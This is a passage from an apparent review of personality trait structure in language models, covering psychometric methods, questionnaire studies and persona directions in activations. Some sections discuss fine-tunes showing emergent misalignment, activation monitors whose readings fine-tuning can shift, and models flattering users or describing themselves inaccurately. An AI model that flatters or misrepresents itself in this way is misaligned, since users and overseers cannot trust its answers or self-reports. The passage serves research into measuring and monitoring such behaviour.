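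These cut-offs are not fully reliable. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, drew 1,000 overlapping subsets from one Big Five survey in Flanders and extracted five factors from each. In 449 of the analyses, the factors came out in a different order from the first subset, so comparing them required deciding which factors corresponded. Among correctly matched pairs, φ ranged from 0.47 to almost 1. No cut-off separated all the true matches from the false ones, even though the subsets had many people in common.

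Choosing the best match among several factors also raises the coefficients that arise by chance. *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* (Korth and Tucker, 1975) uses simulations to estimate these chance values. Hunter and colleagues made a similar baseline by shuffling the scores for each trait independently and repeating the analysis. The 95th percentile of φ in the shuffled data was 0.58, so the φ of 0.69 between models A and C might look high by that baseline.

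φ can also be misleadingly high when all the loadings have the same sign. Suppose a factor has the loadings (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) in one model and (0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9) in another. The traits that define the factor in one model load weakly in the other, but φ is still 1.08 / 1.80 = 0.60. That is the lowest value these loadings can give in any arrangement, and a random arrangement gives 0.80 on average. If the weaker loadings are 0.5 instead of 0.3, φ rises to 0.85 and the two factors meet the conventional standard.

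Lovik and colleagues describe an example from 1964 in which φ could not fall below 0.67 for the same reason. They recommend using the absolute value of each product, which solves a different problem, scales scored in opposite directions. This would not change the result here, and it would make misalignment harder to study because a factor linking care with honesty would look identical to one linking care with dishonesty.

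Correlating the loadings isn't a safe alternative either, because the result depends on the direction in which each trait is scored. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, the correlation is −1, but if the second and fourth traits had been scored in reverse in both models, it would be +1, while φ would stay at 0.60. A more informative check is to see how high φ would be after shuffling one model's loadings among the traits. This check matters most when every trait on the list is harmful, because such traits will probably all load positively on the first factor in every model, which guarantees a fairly high φ.

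### Measurement invariance

Two models can have congruent factors even when their trait scores aren't comparable. The congruence coefficient φ ignores the overall size of the loadings, so it equals 1 even if every loading in one model is half the corresponding loading in the other. A score of 70 for deceit would then correspond to different amounts of the underlying trait in the two models.

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the condition that a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which William Meredith published in 1993:

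F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

F is the distribution of the scores. Once the level of the trait η is known, the group g must make no further difference to it. Leitgöb and colleagues distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which traits measure which factor | No numerical values |
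| Metric | The loadings as well | How the factor covaries with other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the factor too |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The same as at the scalar level |

To test for these levels, researchers fit a series of models with more and more parameters forced to be equal across groups, and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse. One rule of thumb allows a fall of about 0.01 in the comparative fit index, a measure on which a good fit is close to 1. This is stricter than rotating two solutions until they match. Leitgöb and colleagues note that rotation happens after estimation and doesn't test whether the groups have the same loadings.

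Without scalar invariance, two models with the same level of a trait can get different scores. Suppose a deceit score has an intercept of 40 in a model and 50 in its fine-tune, with a loading of 10 in both. If neither is unusually deceitful (η = 0), the fine-tune still scores 10 points higher, perhaps because it has learned to give shorter answers, which the judge rates as evasive. A developer could still compare how much the trait changes in each version, because a one-unit rise adds 10 points to either score. If the fine-tune's loading were only 2, that comparison would fail too, and a serious rise in deceit would barely change the fine-tune's score.

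The same reasoning applies to a monitor that projects activations onto a persona direction. Its reading is a score with its own intercept and loading. To use one alarm threshold for a model and its fine-tunes, a developer needs scalar invariance. A high cosine similarity between their persona directions doesn't establish this, since fine-tuning can shift the reading for every conversation without changing the direction.

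Full invariance is rare in surveys of people, and some methodologists accept partial invariance, in which at least two items keep the same loadings and intercepts in every group. Studies disagree about whether this is enough, though recent simulations suggest it is under various conditions. Other methods, designed for comparing many countries, allow small differences everywhere or large differences in a few items. They might also suit comparing dozens of fine-tunes.

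Sühr and colleagues found in 2023 that personality questionnaires did not meet these standards between humans and language models. In their 2026 paper, they argue that in such cases either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups. Invariance from one model to another is a separate question, because two models could differ from people in the same way and still be comparable with each other.

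### What plays the part of the person

A correlation between traits describes how they vary together across cases. In psychology the cases are usually people, but it is less clear what they should be for language models. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues discussed whether a model is one individual or a population from which each prompt draws a member, and noted that earlier studies had treated models both ways. When they gave models a questionnaire without assigning a persona or fixing the first answer, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at settings that make output more random. Researchers therefore have to get the variation some other way, and the method they choose determines what the factors mean.

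One option is to have a single model play many roles. The factors then show which traits go together among the characters it can portray. This is close to the covariance in the persona selection hypothesis, except that the hypothesis weights the characters as the model does. A researcher with a list of 275 roles normally counts each equally, so a list with many villains will produce a large dimension of good against evil.

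If the cases are fine-tunes, the factors show which traits change together in training, which is the most direct evidence about emergent misalignment. Hunter and colleagues also included prompted versions, so they first subtracted the average effect of each method to avoid mistaking a general difference between prompting and training for a relationship between traits. Their cases still reflect the study's design, because each version was made to raise or lower one trait on the researchers' list. Fine-tunes that developers make for ordinary purposes might vary in other ways.

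Released models are the closest equivalent to a sample of people, but traits may correlate across them because of company policy. If one developer trains its models to be both polite and cautious and another trains for neither, politeness and caution will correlate even if nothing inside a model connects them. Models from the same family also share training data and often derive from the same earlier model, so 50 models provide far fewer than 50 independent cases.

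Some studies of activations compute correlations across the components of a vector instead of across individuals. Geng and colleagues correlated pairs of trait directions across the 3,584 numbers that make up an activation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such a correlation is almost the same as the cosine between the two directions. It shows how similarly the model represents two traits, but not whether the traits rise and fall together in the model's responses. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, their projections onto unit vectors v and w have covariance vᵀΣw, while the cosine between v and w is v·w. Projections onto two perpendicular directions can therefore be strongly correlated.

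### Between models and within one

A structure found by comparing individuals need not exist within any one of them. Psychologists call a case ergodic when the same structure appears both across individuals and within each one. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, which are positively correlated among people and also rise together as one child grows. Speed and accuracy are a standard counterexample. According to *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, faster people are often more accurate, but any one person who tries to respond faster makes more mistakes.

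Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that analyses of differences between people apply to an individual only if everyone has the same structure and that structure stays constant over time. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, reports that when Molenaar and Campbell analysed single individuals' repeated answers to a Big Five questionnaire, some people had two factors, some three and some four, and the items loaded on them differently. Lundh also describes research in which fear and avoidance correlated positively across people, but the correlation within individuals varied and was negative for a few of them.

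The two structures may differ because they have different causes. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* suggests that variation within a person reflects short-term processes, while differences between people accumulate over a long history.

The same distinction applies to models. Suppose three released models score 40, 60 and 80 on both honesty and agreeableness because their developers put different amounts of effort into post-training. The two traits correlate perfectly across the models, but training any one model to be more agreeable might make it flatter users and become less honest. A developer monitoring a single model needs to know how its traits change together, and a factor analysis of leaderboard scores could get the sign of that relationship wrong.

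Even within one model, a correlation between two traits may not predict how an intervention on one will affect the other. Correlations are symmetric, but Hunter and colleagues found that training for honesty and humility clearly reduced narcissism, while training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. A single factor that controls both traits would not produce this asymmetry unless something else interfered, such as a score already near the end of its scale.

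### Comparing activations

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) share coordinates, so cosines between their persona directions are meaningful unless training has reorganised the activations too much. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. This is a weak baseline because almost any observed cosine will exceed it.

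Researchers should subtract the activation shift that all fine-tunes share before they interpret a moderate cosine between two fine-tunes' shifts as evidence that their traits are connected. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base for different traits and measured how each one's average activation had moved. All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour. A shared shift made up about 52% of each vector's length, which would produce cosines of about 0.52², or 0.27, even if the remaining parts were unrelated.

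Separately trained models do not share coordinates. The 500th number in a Qwen activation has no particular relation to the 500th number in a Llama activation, and the two activations may have different numbers of dimensions. Without a learned translation between the two spaces, the cosine between a direction in one model and a direction in the other is meaningless. Researchers can instead compare the models' loadings on the same traits, or their matrices of similarities between traits. The matrices can be compared because each entry, such as the similarity of cruelty to deceit, is a single number in every model, whatever its coordinates.

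The Mantel test compares two matrices of pairwise similarities. Geng and colleagues used it to compare a model's trait directions with human ratings of fictional characters. They calculated the ordinary correlation between the two sets of similarities across all 73,920 pairs of 385 traits. The usual significance test doesn't apply because each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the entries are not independent. They therefore shuffled the trait labels of one matrix 10,000 times, moving its rows and columns together, and recalculated the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one.

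With so many traits, the test can detect very weak relationships. The shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of 0.0037, so a correlation of 0.02 would have been far larger than chance would produce. In a large study, the size of the correlation is therefore more informative than its significance. With only four traits, there are 24 ways to arrange the labels, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.04.

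A large correlation can still have a trivial source, such as near-synonyms. Any system that represents "cruel" as similar to "unkind" will reproduce that part of the human matrix. To check for this, Geng and colleagues linked traits whose human ratings had an absolute correlation of 0.8 or more, then excluded every pair within a linked group. This removed about a fifth of the pairs, and most of the agreement remained.

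General evaluation is harder to exclude. Two models could have a high Mantel correlation even if they shared only a distinction between good and bad traits. With ten good traits and ten bad ones, the correlation would be about 0.86 if, in both models, traits on the same side had a similarity of 0.5 and traits on opposite sides −0.5, apart from random deviations with a standard deviation of 0.2 that were independent between the models. To test for finer shared structure, a researcher would have to remove the good-bad dimension from both matrices and compare what is left.

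### Criteria for a stable structure

Evidence for a stable trait structure in language models has to meet three standards. The dimensions should be few compared with the number of traits, exceed the chance level set by parallel analysis or another suitable baseline, and remain after near-synonyms are removed. If only a contrast between good and bad remains, the evidence supports a single general dimension rather than a structure comparable to the Big Five or HEXACO.

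If the trait structure is stable, the same traits should group together across layers, fine-tunes and models. Agreement between layers is the weakest evidence, because neighbouring layers resemble each other anyway. Fine-tunes are a better test, although they inherit most of their structure from the same checkpoint. Models from different developers are the hardest test, even if much of their training text overlaps. A congruence coefficient of 0.85 indicates similar factors and 0.95 nearly equal ones, but only if shuffled data give much lower values and the loadings don't all have the same sign.

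The groupings should also agree with behaviour. Traits whose directions lie close together should change together in a model's responses, including those not used to find the directions. Steering or training one of these traits should also move the others. This is a substantial requirement. When Hunter and colleagues searched the activations of the 24 fine-tunes for six behavioural factors from their earlier experiment, only empathy appeared more clearly than chance would predict.

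## What models say: trait words and personality questionnaires

The earliest evidence on trait structure in language models comes from studies that examined which trait adjectives a model treats as similar, or gave models personality questionnaires designed for people. Both methods allow direct comparison with human data, but a model can describe a trait accurately without behaving accordingly.

### Trait words

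In 2022, Cutler and Condon repeated a lexical study by Saucier and Goldberg with a language model in place of human raters. The original study had collected 899 sets of self-ratings and peer ratings on 435 adjectives. Cutler and Condon put each adjective into a sentence that began "Those close to me say I have a" and continued with two blanks, the adjective, and the word "personality". They gave the sentences to DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to fill in missing words. DeBERTa computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each blank, and they averaged the two lists to get the adjective's vector. Two adjectives have similar vectors if the model predicts similar words beside them.

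Principal component analysis gave partly similar results for the human ratings and the vectors. The congruence coefficients for the first three components were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, so only the first met the usual standard of 0.85 for fair similarity. These components resemble agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, the three that De Raad's group had found across languages. Neuroticism and openness did not emerge. The fourth component combined words such as "introspective", "philosophical" and "emotional", and only seven adjectives loaded mainly on the fifth.

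Cutler and Condon had tried many sentences and models before settling on these, so they repeated the analysis with eight different sentences, lists of 83 to 17,913 words, and 18 models. The first three components appeared with nearly all the sentences and word lists, but depended heavily on the model. Large general-purpose models produced all three. Several small or specialised models matched the others only on the first, and a model trained to detect toxic comments arranged the adjectives along a single dimension. Training a model to make one kind of good-or-bad judgement may therefore reduce the number of dimensions in its trait structure, but the models also differed in size and design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

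Cutler and Condon also gave a multilingual model the English adjectives together with Spanish translations. The largest component separated English words from Spanish ones, and agreeableness came second. The same analysis applied to activations could also produce a largest component that reflects something other than personality.

The match with human ratings is consistent with both the lexical hypothesis and the systematic distortion hypothesis, and under either one the result is about language. DeBERTa's vectors are activations, but they encode which descriptions go together in writing about people, not which traits would change together if a model's own character changed.

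Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, came closer to studying individuals. They showed models 208 first-person stories, asked for one adjective to describe each author, and recorded the log-probability that the model assigned to each of 100 adjectives. They subtracted each adjective's average from the resulting 208-by-100 table to remove the effect of some words being more common than others, then reduced the table to its main components.

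Five components explained 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched them to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order. The sign of a writer's score on the first component correctly distinguished introverts from extraverts in 90% of cases. Accuracy for the other four traits ranged from 73% to 82%.

This is much weaker evidence for the Big Five than it appears, because GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions that specified whether the author was high or low on each of the Big Five. The instructions covered all 32 combinations, so they made the authors differ in five independent ways. The 100 adjectives were also standard markers of the Big Five. If the instructions had covered only three traits, the same analysis would probably have produced three large components. In Saucier and Goldberg's data, which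 used ratings of real people on a longer list of adjectives, five components explained only 22.4% of the variance.

The components also matched their labels only loosely. "Careless" had the highest loading on the extraversion component. "Anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" had the highest loadings on the openness component, where "intellectual" and "deep" loaded in the same direction as "uncreative". The experiment still shows that a model can infer several distinct traits from a story that never names them. Base models could also do this. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B averaged 79% accuracy across the five traits, compared with 71% for the instruction-tuned version, which fits the idea that knowledge of characters comes from pretraining.

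In a later study, *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) converted 2,818 trait adjectives into embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that represent each word's meaning. They then grouped the embeddings using k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups around central points. None of the six groups corresponded to a recognisable trait. The most cohesive one contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which all have a negative prefix as well as a negative meaning.

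Bouguettaya and Stuart compared these clusters with a Big Five model, built by averaging the embeddings of established marker words for each trait. They applied both to a million Reddit comments. In most communities, more than 83% of the trait adjectives fell into a single cluster. The Big Five categories distinguished the communities better. For example, a forum on marriage contained many words for neuroticism, and one on attention deficit disorder contained many for conscientiousness. On 300 questionnaire items, however, the two models fit almost equally well. The average similarity between an item and the nearest central point was 0.3121 for the Big Five and 0.3082 for the clusters.

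This doesn't refute Cutler and Condon's three components, because clusters and dimensions differ. "Kind" and "cruel" lie at opposite ends of one dimension, but k-means puts them in separate groups without testing whether they are opposites. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that traits may not form the kind of clusters k-means detects, though they got similar results with other clustering methods. They also note that their embedding model may have favoured the Big Five because its developer had fine-tuned it on personality-related text. Their clusters contained nothing like extraversion, Cutler and Condon's second-largest component, so at least that part of the structure depends on the method.

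The most consistent finding across these studies is a contrast between good and bad traits. The leading words of Cutler and Condon's first component included "kind", "intelligent" and "courteous", and in all 18 models this component was also the closest to neuroticism and openness. Bouguettaya and Stuart describe a 2025 analysis by van der Linden, Cutler and others that found one dominant factor in trait language, running from socially undesirable to socially desirable. If the arrangement of a model's persona directions came from trait vocabulary alone, one would expect a strong good-bad dimension, two or three weaker ones, and little agreement beyond that.

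### Human questionnaires

A questionnaire asks a model to apply trait language to itself or to a character it is playing. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues ran the first careful test of whether human questionnaires keep their factors when a model answers them. They began with a simpler problem involving reverse-keyed items. Good questionnaires include these items, so that one describes an extravert and another an introvert. A consistent person agrees with one and disagrees with the other.

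Sühr and colleagues defined agree bias as the average score on the ordinary items minus the average on the reverse-keyed items, after flipping the reverse-keyed answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on the ordinary items and 6 − 5 = 1 on the reversed ones, a bias of 4. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five test online. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of the people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of 1.5.

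Average scores hide this problem. The respondent who agrees with everything gets (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 on every trait if half the items are reversed, and 3 is close to the human average. Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue that a "human-like" personality profile is poor evidence of a human-like personality, because a model could produce one by giving the same answer to every question.

In their main experiment in 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the three models the 60-item BFI-2. Each model answered as 100 different personas, each described by a few short statements, such as one about loving hiking. In human data, principal component analysis with varimax rotation gives five components, one for each trait. Each item loads mainly on its own trait's component, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced this pattern. GPT-4's answers partly separated ordinary items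 from reverse-keyed ones, and the other two models' answers hardly did.

A confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure that the researcher specifies in advance, led to the same conclusion. For the full five-factor model, the comparative fit index ranged from 0.24 to 0.58 in the language models, below the acceptable level of 0.95. The human data also fell short, at 0.71 on a similar questionnaire. Dividing each trait into its three facets made the difference clearer. This raised the average fit from 0.79 to 0.90 in the human data but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.55 in GPT-4 when the model could see its earlier answers. GPT-4's answers therefore differed from the human pattern by more than added noise. Because no language model fitted the five-factor structure on its own, the researchers could not test whether the models' loadings and intercepts equalled the human ones.

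Cronbach's alpha, a common quality check, would have missed all this. It measures how consistently the items on a scale go together, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. Llama 2 scored 0.94 in one setting, compared with 0.87 for people, even though a single factor per trait fitted its answers very badly. A high alpha shows that the items share something, but that may not be the trait the scale is named after.

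The 2026 paper illustrates the failure with an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should depend on openness. In a human sample, the item's loading on openness was 0.60, so openness explained about 36% of the variance in answers. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. This example needs some caution because GPT-4's 100 sets of answers all came from the same prompt without any personas. They differed only through random sampling, and that variation may have no trait structure. Eighteen of the 60 items also had to be left out because GPT-4 answered them identically every time.

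The 2023 experiment had a related limitation, since personas defined by hobbies and family details may not vary much on all five traits. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used more realistic variation and newer models. A digital twin is a language model given information about a real person, such as earlier survey answers, and asked to answer new questions as that person. Zhang and Ma compared the twins' answers to two Big Five questionnaires with the real people's answers. They treated the questionnaire items as points in a network and checked whether related items formed the five expected groups.

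The results were better than in 2023. On the first questionnaire, Gemma-4-31B-it produced the five groups whatever information it had received. The other three models did so in some conditions, and in most of the remaining comparisons the five groups appeared only after items were dropped. But no twin matched the human loadings on that questionnaire. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the twins, and the differences recurred most in neuroticism and openness. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the loadings differed, but the human answers didn't form five clean groups either, so matching them was weaker support for the Big Five.

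Gemma produced the five groups even when it was given only demographic details, which contain little information about whether someone is talkative or tidy. The grouping therefore probably came from what the model had learned about which statements belong together, either from their meaning or from the many published copies of Big Five questionnaires. The stronger loadings fit this explanation, because a model that answers from a general idea of a conscientious person will be more consistent across items than real conscientious people are. Zhang and Ma also found that the twins' answers varied less than human answers and were drawn towards the average.

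Comparisons between models are more relevant to stability than comparisons with people. Zhang and Ma found that models grouped the items more similarly when the prompts contained more detailed information about the person. So some of the agreement between models came from the prompts, and a study that gives every model the same detailed character descriptions will tend to overstate how alike the models are.

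### Answers that make a good impression

People who fill in a questionnaire for a job application tend to present themselves as friendlier, calmer and more organised than they are, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Language models do it too, as we would expect after training that rewards helpful and inoffensive answers.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far it can distort scores. They wrote 50 personas with known levels of the Big Five and gave them to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered 60 statements twice for each persona, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. For each trait, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes:

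d = mean(θ_fake − θ_honest) / SD(θ_fake − θ_honest)

Here θ is the estimated trait level, and the researchers reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive d always means a more flattering answer. With ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits, and every shift was significant.

Such a shift can create a general factor that has nothing to do with how the traits are related. This happens when the pressure to look good varies from case to case, since shifting every case by the same amount would leave the correlations unchanged. Suppose five traits are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and half the cases are under pressure that moves every trait by two standard deviations in the desirable direction. Once neuroticism is reversed, the pressure adds 1 to the variance of each trait and 1 to the covariance of each pair. Each pair then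 correlates at 1/2 = 0.5, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60% of the variance. Even a shift of one standard deviation would produce correlations of 0.2 and a first component with 36% of the variance. Parallel analysis would not detect the problem, because the correlations in the scores are real.

Okada and colleagues measured changes in average scores rather than correlations between traits, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown, but the conditions for it are common. Released models differ in how strongly their developers trained them to be agreeable, and a harmful fine-tune may stop giving the flattering answers that the original model gave. Its questionnaire scores for kindness, honesty and diligence would then fall together, whether or not the traits themselves had changed.

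The remedy that Okada and colleagues tested is forced choice. They arranged the 60 statements in 30 pairs, each with two statements from different traits that were almost equally desirable, and asked which was more accurate and by how much. Their scoring model treats an answer as depending on the difference between the appeal of the right-hand statement, μ_R, and that of the left-hand one, μ_L:

η = (μ_R − μ_L) / √2

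If a bias toward desirable answers affects both items in a pair equally, it cancels out. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The estimates became somewhat less accurate, although most still correlated at 0.50 or more with the levels specified in the personas. Part of that loss may have come from having fewer answers, since 30 pairs give half as many as 60 ratings.

Forced choice has a drawback for the study of misalignment because it removes anything that raises or lowers all desirable traits together, including a real difference between good and bad character. A researcher who found a general factor with rating scales but not with matched pairs would still need evidence from behaviour to tell whether the factor reflected flattering answers or a real dimension of character.

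Post-training seems to produce the pattern expected from socially desirable answering. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire and a test of self-control to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less on most traits. Self-control was related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness in the base models, but in the tuned models it rose with all four desirable traits and fell with neuroticism.

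Han and colleagues interpret this as a more coherent, human-like personality. A tendency to answer favourably that varied between models or prompts would explain the pattern at least as well, because each of these relationships links one flattering answer with another. The strongest was between self-control and extraversion, where human studies have given mixed results.

### Self-description and behaviour

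Han and colleagues then tested whether the self-descriptions predicted behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology, and used human research to predict how each trait should relate to each task. One task was a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, and extraverts should take more risks. To measure sycophancy, they asked a model to judge a moral dilemma, asked again after stating the opposite opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

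Only about 24% of the relationships between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction more often, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

These correlations may be too severe a test. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so its self-descriptions varied only with three system prompts, three temperature settings and random sampling. Trait scores that hardly vary can't predict much of the variation in behaviour. The tasks may also measure something different in models than in people. For instance, a model's poor calibration might reflect how it was trained to express confidence and have little to do with honesty.

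Their experiment with personas avoids the first problem because it changes the self-description on purpose. A prompt to be agreeable strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (coefficient 3.95), but its effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero (0.03). Based on research on humans, we would expect a more agreeable character to give way more often.

Zhang and Ma's digital twins showed a similar gap in newer models. When the twins made decisions instead of describing themselves, their answers mostly correlated below 0.30 with those of the people they represented, and on about half of the tasks they did no better than chance. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but twins based on five of the models refused it in only 0.2% to 9.4% of cases. Even with detailed information about a person, the models still tended to choose the sensible option.

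A large study found more order in models' self-ratings. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to place themselves between 464 pairs of opposites, such as uninspiring and charismatic. They asked about each pair in a separate conversation, so a model could not look back at its earlier answers to stay consistent. They then compared the results with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The self-ratings of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude strongly followed the public's pattern of which traits go together. The self-ratings of open models followed it weakly and often contradicted one another.

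This is good evidence that the leading models have learned a coherent picture of a character and can apply it to themselves one trait at a time. It isn't evidence for a particular number of dimensions, because Prama and colleagues placed the models in a six-dimensional space that earlier research had derived from the fictional characters. The models' answers could not have produced a different set of dimensions. A separate factor analysis of the models would not have been informative, because there were only 22 models for 464 traits.

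The closed models described themselves as something like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Prama and colleagues compared these self-descriptions with documented failures and found that hallucination conflicts with the claim to be precise, sycophancy complicates the claim to be kind, and mistakes by models working as agents contradict the claim to be obedient. They conclude that the same training shapes both self-ratings and behaviour, and that self-ratings should not count as neutral measurements of behaviour. Developers' published guidelines emphasise competence, obedience and honesty, and a model that has learned such a description can repeat it even if it is inaccurate.

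The knowledge a model uses to describe a character may therefore be separate from whatever controls its behaviour. If so, two models could arrange trait words and questionnaire answers identically while fine-tuning changed their behaviour along quite different internal directions. Post-training can also change how models talk about themselves without reorganising those directions. To learn how the directions are arranged, researchers have to extract them from activations recorded while a model is expressing a trait in its responses, and compare them with one another.

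## The geometry of persona directions across layers and models

Researchers who have persona directions for hundreds of roles or traits in the same model can see which directions lie close together and how many dimensions are needed to describe the whole set. In 2026, Lu and colleagues compared roles, and then traits, in three models. Geng and colleagues, the same year, compared traits in one smaller model and checked the result against people's impressions of fictional characters. Both groups found that a few dimensions account for much of the variation, but they interpret the largest dimension differently. Researchers who count dimensions in other ways have found many more.

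### Roles and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used 275 roles, ranging from editor and chef to ghost and swarm. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 responses per role. GPT-4.1-mini then identified responses in which the model fully became the character and those in which it showed some of the character's attributes but still described itself as an AI. A role could have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, if each had at least ten responses. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

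After the average vector was subtracted, a principal component analysis of role vectors from a middle layer needed 4 components to account for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The same number of random vectors would need more than 200, but that baseline is too weak to show that the shared structure is specific to roles. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others whatever a model is writing about, so averages over 400 arbitrary topics might also need few components.

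The first component had fantastical characters such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role aligned with this component in each model, and these loadings correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Because the analysis subtracts the average role first, such a correlation should be close to a congruence coefficient, and 0.92 would count as fair similarity by the usual cut-offs.

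They also had the models answer the same questions without a role. On a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the next nine components it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle. Lu and colleagues concluded that the first component measures resemblance to the default Assistant. They then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference of averages at each layer ℓ:

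a(ℓ) = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors

The cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Since 0.71² is about 0.5, at least half of the axis's squared length lies along the component, but the two are not interchangeable. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages because the first component need not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of their three main models, the default Assistant did not lie at either end of the first component.

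The first component is probably stronger because many roles appear in the data twice, once with the model calling itself an AI and once without. Qwen has 463 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 188 of its roles are paired this way. These pairs build a contrast between Assistant and character into the data. Analyzing only the fully played roles would show how much of the component depends on that contrast.

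### The same analysis with traits

Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles and extracted the directions with the usual contrastive method. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama.

In Gemma and Qwen, the first component ran from calm, methodical and conscientious to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it ran from diplomatic and supportive to flippant, petty and bitter. The second component ran from literal and grounded to poetic and metaphorical in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, it separated concise traits from curious and charismatic ones. The third component mostly contrasted approachable traits with erudite ones.

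The correlations between models show how far the components agree:

| Component | Roles | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 for all pairs | Above 0.81 for all pairs |
| Second | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma | 0.86 for Qwen and Llama, above 0.70 with Gemma |
| Third | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma | 0.91 for Qwen and Llama, above 0.72 with Gemma |

Agreement between models falls quickly after the first component for roles but hardly falls for traits. A likely reason is that each role has its own subject matter. An archaeologist talks about ruins and a chef about food, and different models may represent those subjects differently. The subtraction removes most of the subject matter from trait directions. The trait results are therefore the better guide to whether models share a trait structure, and they support the idea more strongly than the role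 results, which Lu and colleagues put first.

None of the three trait components matches a single Big Five trait. The first combines conscientiousness with emotional stability and, in Llama, agreeableness, much like Digman's stability factor. Gemma's second component is curious and charismatic at one end and somewhat resembles his plasticity factor. These comparisons rely on lists of the traits at each component's extremes, which leave a lot of room for interpretation. Lu and colleagues chose their labels the same way.

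The agreement between models may also come partly from the materials. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the trait descriptions, and every model received the same prompts. Zhang and Ma's digital twins became more alike when their prompts contained more detail, and detailed prompts could have the same effect here.

### Comparison with human impressions

Lu and colleagues had no human data to compare with their components. Geng and colleagues used data from an online quiz in which 3.4 million participants gave 77 million ratings of fictional characters, on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as similar if people tend to give the same characters high ratings on both. These similarities are very consistent, correlating at 0.998 between two random halves of the participants.

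On the model's side, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct situations that could bring out either end of a scale. The prompt named a trait and a character known for it, such as cunning and Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. Each end of a scale had five characters and ten situations, and the model responded three times to each combination, giving 150 responses. A judge model then removed those that did not clearly express the trait.

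The model's trait similarities correlated with the human ones at 0.765 across all pairs of the 385 traits, and at 0.708 without pairs of near-synonyms. The match was closest for scales such as empath to psychopath and poorest for scales that mean little for most characters, such as Greek to Roman.

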